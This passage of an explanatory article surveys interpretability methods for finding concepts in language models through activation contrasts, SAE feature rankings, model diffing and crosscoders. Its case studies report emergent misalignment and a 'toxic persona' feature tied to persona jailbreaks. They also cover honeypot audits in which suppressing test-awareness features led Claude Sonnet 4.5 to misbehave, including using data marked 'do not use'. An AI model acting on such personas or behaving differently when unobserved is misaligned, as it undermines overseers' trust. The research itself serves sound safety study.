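The team then tested each vector on 50 questions it had not used to build that vector. In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. But adding the vector for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, slightly reduced the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60.

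Templeton and colleagues (2024) used a stricter contrast. They looked for features that were active on every prompt in one set, and often also required that the features be inactive on a set of "negative" prompts. The negative prompts were especially useful for images, because some features were strongly active on many images regardless of content. When the team excluded features that were active on a picture of Taylor Swift, the top four for a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge were the feature for the bridge, two for San Francisco and its phone numbers, and one for landmarks and nature trails.

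An all-or-nothing filter is quick and works with a handful of prompts, but with more prompts it can reject features that match the concept. Tian and colleagues found that features in their largest dictionaries activated, on average, on about 87% of the texts they should. If a feature with that rate misses texts independently, it will pass a filter of ten positive prompts only about a quarter of the time. Scores based on averages avoid this problem, since a feature can miss a few examples and still rank highly.

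Templeton and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on a small dataset of secure and vulnerable code. The classifier uses a weighted sum of feature activities to predict whether code is secure or vulnerable. It led them to a feature for security vulnerabilities that was also active on images of people bypassing security measures.

### Ranking features

Researchers rank SAE features by running both sets of examples through the model and the SAE's encoder, then comparing how active each feature is on each set. The encoder gives one number per feature for each token, so before comparing the sets, they reduce these to one number per feature for each example, which is called pooling.

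Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, use the maximum:

$$a_j(x) = \max_t f_j(x, t)$$

Here $f_j(x,t)$ is the activity of feature $j$ on token $t$. The team compared 1,000 passages of step-by-step reasoning with 1,000 other passages, each cut to at most 64 tokens. If a feature has an activity of 8 on one of 64 tokens and zero on the rest, its maximum is 8 but its average is 0.125. The maximum is therefore good at picking up brief signals. It also tends to be higher in longer texts, because a feature has more tokens on which it could be active, so the texts should be similar in length. An average may be better for a property that extends over a whole reply, such as its tone.

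The simplest score is the difference between a feature's average pooled activity on the two sets. A drawback is that it favours features with large numbers. Cohen's *d*, the main score that Ma and colleagues use, divides the difference by the spread of the feature's activity within the sets:

$$\text{Cohen's } d = \frac{\bar a_{j,A} - \bar a_{j,B}}{s_j}$$

Suppose one feature averages 10 on set A and 8 on set B, with a standard deviation of 8. A second feature averages 1 on set A and 0.2 on set B, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The first has the larger raw difference, 2 compared with 0.8. But Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference by the standard deviation, is 0.25 for the first and 1.6 for the second, so the second separates the sets much more reliably.

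A third option is the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the values:

$$\text{AUROC}_j = P\big(a_j(x_A) > a_j(x_B)\big)$$

Here $x_A$ and $x_B$ are random examples from the two sets, and a tie usually counts as half. AUROC is easy to interpret, but it can underrate narrow features. A feature that is active on 30% of set A and never on set B gives no false alarms, yet its AUROC is only 0.65, because most comparisons are ties at zero.

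Other scores ignore how strongly a feature activates and use only how often it does. *Qwen-Scope* subtracts the share of clean texts that activate a feature from the share of toxic texts that do. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) calculates how much information one gains about which of two datasets a text came from by checking whether a feature is active. A feature that is active 10% of the time in one dataset and never in the other gives about seven times as much information as one that is active 55% and 45% of the time, though both gaps are ten percentage points. Scores like these narrow the list of features before anyone has to interpret them, which is useful because Morise's SAE has 65,536 features and he considers it unrealistic to interpret them all.

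The choice of score may matter less than the choice of examples. In one of their models, Ma and colleagues ranked features by Cohen's *d*, by AUROC and by the ratio of how often each feature was active on the two sets. The three lists of 100 features overlapped substantially. When they kept the score but changed the collection of reasoning texts, the old and new lists shared only 11 to 32 features, depending on the model and layer. Each ranking depends on the two sets being compared, so a researcher who wants a feature for reasoning in general needs examples from several sources.

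A high rank doesn't mean that a feature is a good detector by itself. In the ranking by AUROC, the top 100 features had an average AUROC of only 0.667. Some of a concept's features may also rank low because of feature splitting. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested this by steering Gemma 2 2B with groups of 100 features. Each group contained the top 50 and another 50 chosen at random from those ranked roughly 50th to 150th. Some of these groups steered the model better than the top 100 did. They propose looking for features whose directions are similar to those of the top-ranked ones, which also doesn't require labels.

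### Chance hits

Ranking a large dictionary means running tens of thousands of tests at once. Suppose that a researcher tests 65,536 features and counts any with $p < 0.01$ as a hit, where $p$ is the probability of a difference at least this large by luck. Even if no feature truly differs between the sets, the expected number of hits is

$$65{,}536 \times 0.01 \approx 655$$

About half of these will appear to favour set A, and a researcher who reads through their top examples will probably find a few that seem to fit the behaviour. (Features that are never active on either set can't produce hits, so the number would be somewhat lower in practice.)

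The problem is worse with small sets. With five examples in each, a feature that is active on a random half of all texts has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being active on everything in set A and nothing in set B. If all 65,536 features behaved like this, about 64 of them would separate the sets perfectly by chance. Most features are active much less often, so perfect separation by chance is rarer than this, but a perfect score can still be weak evidence that a feature represents the intended concept.

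One way to guard against chance differences is to set a stricter significance threshold. Ma and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 65,536 features, this means accepting only differences that would arise by chance less than about once in 6.5 million tests. They also require a minimum effect size, because even a tiny, useless difference can pass a significance test if the sets are large enough.

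Researchers can also guard against chance hits by choosing features on one part of the data and testing only those features on the rest. Of 655 chance hits, about seven would pass the same test on new examples. The second test also gives a fairer score for the features that pass. The top feature in a long list usually ranks there partly by chance, so its original score tends to be too high. For each language in its toxicity dataset, *Qwen-Scope* used 4,000 examples to choose features and another 1,000 to test them.

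However, held-out examples usually come from the same source as the others and have the same confounds. In the cooking conversations, a feature for apologies would pass the second test as easily as the first.

### Raw differences and feature rankings

A researcher can thus use the difference in means directly or a ranking of SAE features. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) explains that the difference in means is calculated from examples of the behaviour, while an SAE learns its features from the model's activations in general. The SAE features therefore exist before anyone chooses a contrast, and the contrast can only select from them.

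The two are closely related. An activation equals the SAE's reconstruction plus an error $e$, so the difference in means is

$$\bar h_A - \bar h_B = \sum_j (\bar f_{j,A} - \bar f_{j,B})\, d_j + (\bar e_A - \bar e_B)$$

where $d_j$ now stands for the direction of an SAE feature. (This holds when the researcher averages over tokens. With the maximum, the parts no longer add up to the whole.) A feature ranking uses only the differences inside the sum. If the dictionary has no feature for a concept, and other features do not capture it between them, the concept will be in the error term. A ranking will then miss it, but the raw difference will include it. In the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained, the error could be as much as 35% of the variance, which leaves room for many missing concepts.

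A ranking is easier to read than a raw difference, which is only a long list of numbers. A researcher can steer with a raw difference or use it as a detector, but it comes with no list of activating texts and may be a mixture, as in the cooking example. A ranking gives a short list of separate candidates. If the dictionary has one feature for backing down and another for apologising, both will appear, and the researcher can see that the contrast contained two differences. A ranking can also show a difference that cancels out in the raw average, if the SAE has learned one feature for each of the two opposite directions.

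Mayne and colleagues found that calculating the raw difference first and then passing it through the SAE's encoder gives a misleading picture of which features it contains. SAEs learn to reconstruct ordinary activations, which are much larger than the difference between two averages and contain some components present for every text. The difference is small and lacks those components, so most of what the encoder returns reflects its own built-in offset. When the team encoded the corrigibility vector, the most active feature had an activity of 95.04. When they encoded a vector of zeros, the same feature was the most active, at 89.06, and four of the top five features were the same.

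Making the vector larger doesn't restore the missing components. The encoder also can't return negative numbers, so it gives zero for features that are more active on set B. Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the examples in each set first and then subtracting, as feature rankings do, but each difference then includes the errors from two reconstructions.

### Where the two sets come from

Before calculating anything, the researcher has to decide which examples go in which set. How much they need to know in advance depends on how they sort the examples.

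#### Prompts written from a trait's name

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, start with a trait that someone has named and described. *PERSONA* (2026) uses this kind of pipeline. A language model reads the description and writes system prompts that encourage the trait, others that suppress it, questions that should bring it out, and a scoring guide. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of system prompt, and the persona vector is the difference between its average activations in the two cases. The vectors worked about as well when different language models wrote the prompts, so the method doesn't seem to depend on a particular one.

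In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used similar methods for 275 roles, such as "editor" and "jester". For each role, they used five system prompts and 240 questions to generate 1,200 responses. A judge model then checked whether each response was in character, and the researchers discarded those that were not. This check matters because a model told to be a jester may still answer as an ordinary assistant, which would weaken the contrast.

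This kind of contrast doesn't depend on labels, but someone still has to think of a trait, such as "jester", before they can write a prompt for it. Keyword search has the same limitation.

Lu and colleagues also subtracted the average of all the role vectors from the model's average activation when it was behaving normally. This contrast measures how far the model is from its usual character, a concept that none of the 275 role names describes.

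#### The same prompts, sorted by what the model did

Models often give different responses to the same prompt. Researchers can collect these responses, sort them by behaviour and compare the activations. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, studied models that became broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of harmful examples. For one of these, a small Qwen model trained on bad medical advice, they collected 69 prompts, each with one acceptable and one harmful response from the model, and used 50 of the pairs to calculate directions. They averaged the activations over each response before comparing them, so that long responses did not count for more than short ones.

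Both responses in a pair follow the same prompt and come from the same model, so the prompt's topic can't explain the difference. The responses can still differ in other ways, and Haseeb and Tahir warn that their directions may partly represent content or style. But adding the direction did make the medical model more harmful, raising the number of responses judged misaligned from 12 to 17 out of 20.

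To sort the responses, the researchers needed a way to recognise harmful ones. They didn't need to know what inside the model produced them, whereas a keyword search requires a description of the concept that the feature represents. The cause might be a concept with an obvious name, such as malice, or something that nobody would have thought to search for.

#### Successes and failures

Researchers can sometimes sort the examples with an objective test. For instance, a researcher could ask a model to write the same program many times and separate the versions that pass a set of tests from those that fail, without needing a theory of why the model fails. It would be best to compare attempts at the same problem, since otherwise the failures would mostly come from harder problems and the researcher might find a feature for difficulty instead.

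*Qwen-Scope* contrasts normal writing with texts in which the model got stuck repeating itself endlessly. For each repeated token in the stuck texts, the team compared feature activity at its first and last appearances and picked out the features whose activity had increased most. Because the token is the same both times, its identity can't explain the increase, but its later position in the text could. The team also looked at ordinary text, which helps to separate the effect of position from that of endless repetition.

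#### One model against another

In model diffing, the examples can be identical and the model changes instead. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models before and after fine-tuning, which is additional training on a smaller dataset. If $h^{\text{ft}}$ is the activation in the fine-tuned model and $h^{\text{base}}$ the activation in the original for the same token, the difference is

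$$\delta = h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}$$

The team averaged this difference over 10,000 texts unrelated to the fine-tuning, separately for each of the first five tokens, in the middle layer. They treated the purpose of the fine-tuning as unknown and did not use its data. Even so, the average differences contained readable clues about what the model had learned.

Comparing a fine-tuned model with the original doesn't require anyone to sort examples or suspect a particular behaviour. Both models receive the same text, so subtracting their activations largely cancels the content of the text and leaves the effect of the additional training. The subtraction makes sense only if a direction means roughly the same thing in both models. This is plausible when one model is a lightly modified copy of the other, but there is no reason to expect it of two models trained separately. The comparison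 also reveals only what the training changed, so a concept that both models use in the same way cancels out.

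## Concepts that contrasts found and no one had searched for

The best-known example of an unexpected concept found by contrast comes from comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. Early in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. It wasn't clear what inside the model connected the two behaviours.

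### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for the connection in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They first reproduced the effect by training models on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked the GPT-4o model trained on bad car maintenance advice for ten quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

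The team points out that people would describe the training ("producing insecure code") in different words from its effect ("being generally evil"). This makes it hard to know what to search for. A search for insecure code would probably find features for security vulnerabilities, like the one in Claude 3 Sonnet, and these wouldn't explain why bad advice about cars has a similar effect.

The team used model diffing instead. They had trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o before it became a chat assistant. They took 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world, and ran them through the original chat model and nine misaligned versions of it. Then they ranked all the features by how much their average activity increased from the original model to the misaligned versions.

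To find out which of these features affected behaviour, the team took the top 1,000 and steered the original GPT-4o with each one at a fixed strength. They kept the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers, tried each at 15 strengths, and chose the highest strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. They then focused on the ten features with the largest effects.

Each feature's number is its place in the original ranking. The strongest was #10, and six of the ten ranked between 249th and 573rd. The contrast therefore worked very well for narrowing two million features to a thousand, but a researcher who read only the first hundred would have missed most of the important features.

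The team found #10 before they worked out what it represents. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a transcript of wartime airmen joking about firing at mansions. In chats, it is most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. It responds especially to jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character with no rules. The tokens it promotes include "killing", "attackers" and "executions". The team called it the "toxic persona" feature because it seemed to represent a type of character rather than a single trait.

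Several tests supported this description. The feature's peak activity distinguished persona jailbreaks from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other kinds of jailbreak with 0.93. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. In the main set of fine-tuned models, the increase in the feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

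Many of the other nine features involved sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice (#89), sarcastic characters in fiction (#55) and understatement (#249). Steering with the toxic persona led to more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire (#31) did cause factual errors.

None of these concepts is hard to name. If #10 had a good label, someone who typed "evil" or "toxic" might well have found it. But in a dictionary of this size, "evil" could also match many other features, such as those for horror films or theology, and the search wouldn't show which had changed during training. The sarcasm features are a better example of something nobody would have looked for, because sarcasm has no obvious connection with insecure code.

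The labels might also have been poor. The team notes that these features are often active on tokens with no obvious relation to the concept. A labelling model that saw only the airmen's transcript could easily have concluded that #10 was about aerial warfare.

Wang and colleagues describe their study as a relatively straightforward case. They already knew about the misbehaviour, had prompts that brought it out, and had a model that could grade it. The fine-tuning was also brief, so misalignment was probably one of the largest changes. They also ranked the features using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 prompts, and the toxic persona and three sarcasm features still came in the top 100. This suggests the ranking can work when nobody knows what has gone wrong. The steering step still needed a test for misalignment, and the team did not know how well it would work without one.

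### The same search in four open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the search in August 2026 on open models from three families. They compared each misaligned model with a copy of the original that they had fine-tuned on good answers in the same field (medicine, law or computer security), rather than with the original itself. This contrast is tighter because whatever a model learns just from reading about the field should cancel out.

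Most of the top 200 features in each comparison represented things like the structure of the prompt and had no apparent link to misalignment. The team picked 25 to 39 features per model whose labels looked relevant, such as those mentioning jailbreaks, manipulation or mockery. They then steered the aligned models with each one, and about a fifth caused misalignment.

| Model | Features that caused misalignment | Strongest feature, by its label | Misaligned answers when steering with it |
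|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 9 of 29 | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7 of 39 | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 33 | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5 of 25 | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% |

Fine-tuning produced a rate of at most 35% in any of the models, so the strongest feature in Gemma 3 had a larger effect than the bad training data did. That feature resembles OpenAI's toxic persona and is active on attempts to talk the assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode. The three strongest features in Gemma 2 are less like a villain. They produced grandiose declarations about ruling the world, rigid moral rules about gender, and speeches calling people to a common cause.

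Choosing features by their labels helped in this study. When the team instead steered with 50 random features per model from the same top 200, the average misalignment rate was 0.2% or less in each of the three models for which they report it, compared with 2% to 5% for the features chosen by label. A feature's place in the ranking did not predict how strongly it would steer the model. So the contrast produced a shortlist, and the team then used a kind of search by label to choose which features to test.

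The team warns that this selection may have missed features whose labels don't sound relevant. The near-zero result for random features suggests that the selection didn't miss many strong ones within the shortlist. Stopping at 200 may have missed more, because OpenAI found some of its ten features far down its list, although its dictionary was much larger.

Vetter and colleagues also looked for the web pages that most strongly activated the harmful features. For the villain features, these pages came mainly from a few topics. The pages that activated the sarcasm features varied widely in subject and genre, and shared mainly a mocking tone. For some features, no single topic accounted for more than a tenth of the top pages. Searching by topic would be a poor way to find features like these.

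### Earlier and later versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, from 2025, describes a similar comparison, made before the model's release and without starting from a known fault. Auditors compared the finished model with an early version from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They trained an SAE on the middle layer of one version and checked that it also worked on others. They then looked for the features whose average activity had increased most on several sets of prompts.

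Some of the prompts were honeypots, which are artificial scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. One might give the model a chance to delete evidence against itself, for instance. On these and similar tests, the ten features that had increased most included several with the following labels:

- fake or suspicious content
- machine-generated text
- fictional content and entities
- rationalism and AI safety

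The last of these is active on text from websites such as LessWrong, where people discuss how AI systems might misbehave. Together, the four suggest that the finished model represented the scenarios as artificial more strongly than the early version did. For the main honeypot set, the auditors measured activity only on the prompts, so the increase could not have come from the model's remarks about being in a test.

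Someone searching for these features by keyword would probably have typed "test" or "evaluation". Neither word is in any of the four labels, and "test" would also match features for school exams and software. But Anthropic's staff had replaced the automatic labels of all four features with their own, so it is unclear what text a search would have had to match. The staff also had a strong hint about what to look for, because the model had begun to write more often that it was in a test. Without that hint, it would have been harder to tell which entries in the top-ten lists were important, since the same lists contained features for word fragments, JavaScript code and the colons in a data format.

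The auditors then checked whether such features affected behaviour. On 100 honeypot prompts, the finished model said it suspected a test more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. They suppressed 14 directions one at a time. Ten were features, including these four, and the rest were differences between pairs of prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one. Suppressing any of the 14 made the model voice suspicion less often, and suppressing some of them raised the rate of misbehaviour, to 8% or 9% at most. Suppressing ten random features had smaller effects on voiced suspicion and caused no misbehaviour.

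In longer simulated conversations, suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature increased several kinds of bad behaviour. In one conversation, the unmodified model refused to train on user data marked "do not use", but with the feature suppressed, it used the data while noting that this broke the rules.

This is good evidence that the features were involved, but the result varied between tests. On a set of scenarios about financial crime, suppressing the directions caused no misbehaviour. Anthropic also couldn't rule out that some of the directions mixed awareness of being tested with ethical behaviour, in which case suppressing them would have removed both. In 2026, Anthropic reported that a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, also seemed largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use in its internal representations, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

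### Crosscoders and models from different developers

These comparisons all involved versions of a single model. Directions don't correspond between models from different companies, and the activations may even have different numbers of dimensions. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one dictionary for both models.

It works like an SAE with two sets of directions. The crosscoder reads the activations of models A and B on the same text and produces a single list of feature activities $f_j$. It then has to rebuild both activations from that list (leaving out the constant offsets):

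$$h^A \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^A \qquad\qquad h^B \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^B$$

Each feature has a direction $d_j^A$ in one model and another direction $d_j^B$ in the other. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge would have a direction of reasonable length in each. If only model A represents some concept, $d_j^B$ should be close to zero, because the feature is no help in rebuilding model B's activation. Researchers can therefore find differences between the models by comparing lengths:

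$$R_j = \frac{\|d_j^A\|}{\|d_j^A\| + \|d_j^B\|}$$

A value near 0.5 means the models share the feature, near 1 means it belongs to A, and near 0 means it belongs to B.

In practice, crosscoders tend to learn shared features, because a feature that helps reconstruct both activations reduces the error more than a feature that helps with only one. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) found that even the 500 most Llama-specific features had an average $R$ of only 0.89. They therefore reserved part of the dictionary for each model. For the 5% of features reserved for A, $d_j^B$ is fixed at zero, so these features can represent what is specific to A. On artificial data with known differences, this version found more of the true differences but usually also raised more false alarms.

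Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, and then OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with a version of Qwen3-8B from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They trained each crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations, half from web text and half from chats. Because the models split text into tokens differently, the researchers first had to match the stretches of text that the tokens covered.

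The researchers found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in both Chinese models. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. It produced something like propaganda when the researchers turned the feature up, and a more truthful answer when they turned it down. Qwen also had narrower features for official positions on Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. GPT-OSS had a feature that made the model say it was ChatGPT, and another that controlled refusals on copyright grounds. When the researchers turned the copyright feature up, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they turned it down, the model stopped refusing, but it mostly made up text instead of reproducing the copyrighted work.

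The researchers checked that these features belonged to only one model. They trained a separate linear map to translate activations from one model to the other, used it to translate each feature's direction, and steered each model with its version of the direction. If the other model had the same concept in a similar form, the translated direction should have had a similar effect. A judge model rated how similar the effects were, and all the main features got the highest score for exclusivity. This shows that the other model has no matching direction that a linear map can find. Llama may still contain information about the Chinese Communist Party's views.

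The broad Communist Party feature appeared in all five training runs, which used different random starts and different numbers of reserved features. The feature for American exceptionalism appeared in four runs, and the narrower Chinese features appeared in only two or three, so a single crosscoder can miss a real difference.

Most of these would have been easy to find with a label search if someone had thought to try "Chinese Communist Party", "censorship" or "copyright". The researchers had expected to find the political features because of earlier work. They had not known about the copyright refusals, which makes that feature the clearest discovery of the study. Labels also helped the researchers find it. Most features in the reserved sections did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so the researchers used automatic labels to pick out those that looked concerning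 before testing them.

Ordinary crosscoders do poorly on the smaller changes that come from narrow fine-tuning, because these contribute so little to the total reconstruction error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a second objective that applies to the difference between the two models:

$$\Big\|\,(h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}) - \sum_{j \in \text{not shared}} f_j\,(d_j^{\text{ft}} - d_j^{\text{base}})\Big\|^2$$

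Shared features cannot contribute to this sum, so the unshared features must account for whatever fine-tuning changed. Part of the training data consisted of ordinary prompts with replies from one model or the other, to make the changes easier to detect.

The team tested this on ten fine-tuned models and recovered features that affected the trained behaviours. In a model with emergent misalignment, they found a feature that they, like OpenAI, call a toxic persona. It is active on text about role-play, seduction and manipulation, but also on text about cryptocurrency and risky investments, so it isn't quite the same as OpenAI's feature.

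Another of the models acquired a hidden preference from training on sequences of numbers. One of its strongest features was active on numbers together with cats. Someone who had seen only the training data would have had no reason to search for "cats".

### Whether the model recognises a name

Contrasts within a single model can also find concepts about the model itself. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) studied why language models sometimes invent facts about people and things they have no information about, and sometimes decline to answer. They looked for an internal signal of whether the model recognised a name.

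They collected the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs, and tested Google's Gemma 2 models on facts about each one. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the names in between. They then compared how often each SAE feature was active on the last token of known and unknown names. They scored each feature by its worst result across the four categories, so a feature that worked only for basketball players would score badly. They also left out features active on more than 2% of ordinary tokens.

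The best features were in the middle layers of the model. One was active on known names, such as "LeBron James", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". Another was active on unknown ones, such as "Wilson Brown" (an invented player), "20 Angry Men", "Turquoise Submarine" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The team also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The features for unknown names were active more often on these titles, and the features for known names less often.

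The two features also affected the model's answers. The team put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Turning up the "unknown" feature made it refuse almost every time. With this feature turned up, the model answered a question about LeBron James's birthplace by saying that it couldn't provide personal details. Turning up the "known" feature had a smaller, opposite effect. The model had declined to say when Wilson Brown was born, but with the feature turned up it called him a professional baseball player and gave a date of birth. The team compared these results with steering by ten random features. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

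The "unknown" feature seems to work partly through attention. Some attention heads (the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens) normally attend to the name and retrieve facts about it. Turning up the feature made them attend to the name less, even when the model had learned facts about it. The SAEs came from the base models, before any chat training, yet their features controlled refusals in the chat models. To the team, this suggests that chat training made use of an existing signal.

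A keyword search would probably have missed these features, because they are active on names and a researcher might have searched for "hallucination", "uncertainty" or "I don't know". They would also be difficult to label. A labelling model that received a list of players, films and songs might reasonably label the feature "famous names". The text doesn't show whether Gemma can recall anything about a name, so the labelling model would have to infer this from the pattern. A larger labelling model might also recognise many of the names that Gemma doesn't.

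Ferrando and colleagues also took only the questions that an earlier Gemma chat model had tried to answer, and contrasted the correct answers with the wrong ones. The best feature predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73, so it was informative but far from reliable. In ordinary text, it is active on phrases such as "for reasons unknown" and on reports of a fire whose cause is still under investigation. A search for "unknown information" would probably have found this feature, but it would not have revealed that the feature also tends to be active when the model is about to answer a question incorrectly, for example by naming the wrong director for a film.

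### Chess concepts without names

In all these cases, people could describe the concept once they had found it. The clearest example of a concept with no word for it comes from AlphaZero, which is not a language model but a Google DeepMind system that plays chess using a neural network and a search through possible moves. It has no text labels to search. It learned by playing against itself and never saw human games, so there is no reason for its concepts to match the ones that players have names for.

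Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, contrasted good and bad plans. From a given position, AlphaZero considers many lines of play, each a sequence of moves and replies. The team took the line it preferred and several that it judged to be worse. They then looked for a vector $v$ that satisfied

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \;\ge\; v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

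at every step $t$, where $z_t^{+}$ is the network's activation in the better line and $z_t^{-}$ the activation in a worse one. If the plan works by preventing something, the inequality goes the other way. Many vectors can meet these conditions, so the method favours those that use few of the activation's dimensions. Unlike a difference in means, this does not average over many examples. A single position gives enough conditions to define a candidate, and the team then used the vector to find other positions where the same conditions held.

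The method produced many candidates, which the team filtered in several ways. First, they used only positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, which favours ideas that it learned late in training. They then tested whether they could teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions showing the concept. They trained this version on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

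The last filter was for novelty. The team kept a concept only if they could rebuild its vector more accurately from activations in AlphaZero's own games than from activations in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The team gave them no names for the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

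| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 51 after. Scores went up for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and went down for two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first placed the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into a pawn move that weakened the king's position, and then moved it to the same square. A few moves later, this small weakness let AlphaZero sacrifice its queen for a lasting advantage. Players already have names for queen sacrifices and for provoking weaknesses, but AlphaZero combined them in positions where a strong player wouldn't think to, which seemed new.

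The researchers described this concept roughly as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive goals. That description could apply to a great deal of good chess, so it would be of little use as a label even if AlphaZero had a searchable list of them. The example positions seem to have conveyed the idea better, since the grandmaster who studied them went from zero out of four to two out of four.

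The study is small, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. Nobody took both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines in between, so some of the improvement may have come from practice, or from learning to expect strange moves. It is also uncertain how distinct the concepts are. The team admits that it isn't obvious what the examples of one concept have in common, so a concept that nobody can name might be several old ideas that share a vector rather than a new one. Earlier versions of AlphaZero trained on a concept's positions also improved more on random positions than versions trained on random positions did, so part of the benefit may be that these positions are good training material in general.

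### The searches that nobody ran

The researchers seldom searched the labels as well, so these studies don't prove that contrasts find concepts that label searches miss. To test that claim, a team would have to write down likely queries in advance, run them on the labels of the same dictionary, and record where the important features ranked in the results.

This is impossible with AlphaZero because there are no labels. With GPT-4o and Claude, people wrote or rewrote the labels of the important features after finding them, so searching those labels now would overstate how well a search would have worked at the time. The studies of open models and of crosscoders came closest, since both used labels to choose among features that a contrast had already shortlisted. Neither shows what searching the same labels across the whole dictionary would have found.

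## How a contrast can point to the wrong thing, or to nothing

Confounds are hard to avoid when text with the property of interest is also written in a distinctive way. Suppose set A contains worked solutions to maths problems and set B contains ordinary web pages. Set A contains more reasoning, but the sets also differ in subject, tone and how often the word "therefore" appears, and a feature that responds to any of these differences could score highly.

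### Features that looked like reasoning

Several research teams have compared step-by-step reasoning with other text, picked out the SAE features that differed most, and described them as reasoning features. Ma and colleagues repeated this comparison across six open models, varying the layer, dataset and ranking score to give 22 configurations. The two reasoning datasets were difficult maths problems with detailed solutions and general questions with the reasoning written out. The team took the top 100 features in each configuration, usually ranked by Cohen's *d*. In the 14 main configurations, their average *d* was between 0.68 and 1.04, so these features separated the two kinds of text fairly well.

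The team then tested whether the features could become active without any reasoning in the text. For each feature, they listed the tokens on which it was most active in the reasoning texts, and inserted a few of these into 64-token passages of ordinary text. In the simplest version, they put three such tokens at the start. In others, they scattered the tokens through the passage, replaced existing words, or inserted phrases of two or three tokens. Three tokens make up less than 5% of a passage, too little to turn ordinary text into reasoning. The team compared each feature's activity on 500 altered and 500 unaltered passages, and classified the feature by the kind of insertion that affected it most.

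In the main configurations, inserting tokens raised the activity of 45% to 90% of the features by at least 0.2 standard deviations, the team's lowest threshold. In the other eight, the share ranged from 43% to 96%. A rise of 0.2 is small, so many of these features responded only slightly. But 23% to 66% of the features in the main configurations rose by at least 0.8, a large effect. In one configuration of Gemma 3 12B, average activity was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after the insertions and 558 on real reasoning. The medians were further apart, at 26, 69 and 144, so the inserted tokens reproduced only part of the usual response.

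#### Counterexamples written by a language model

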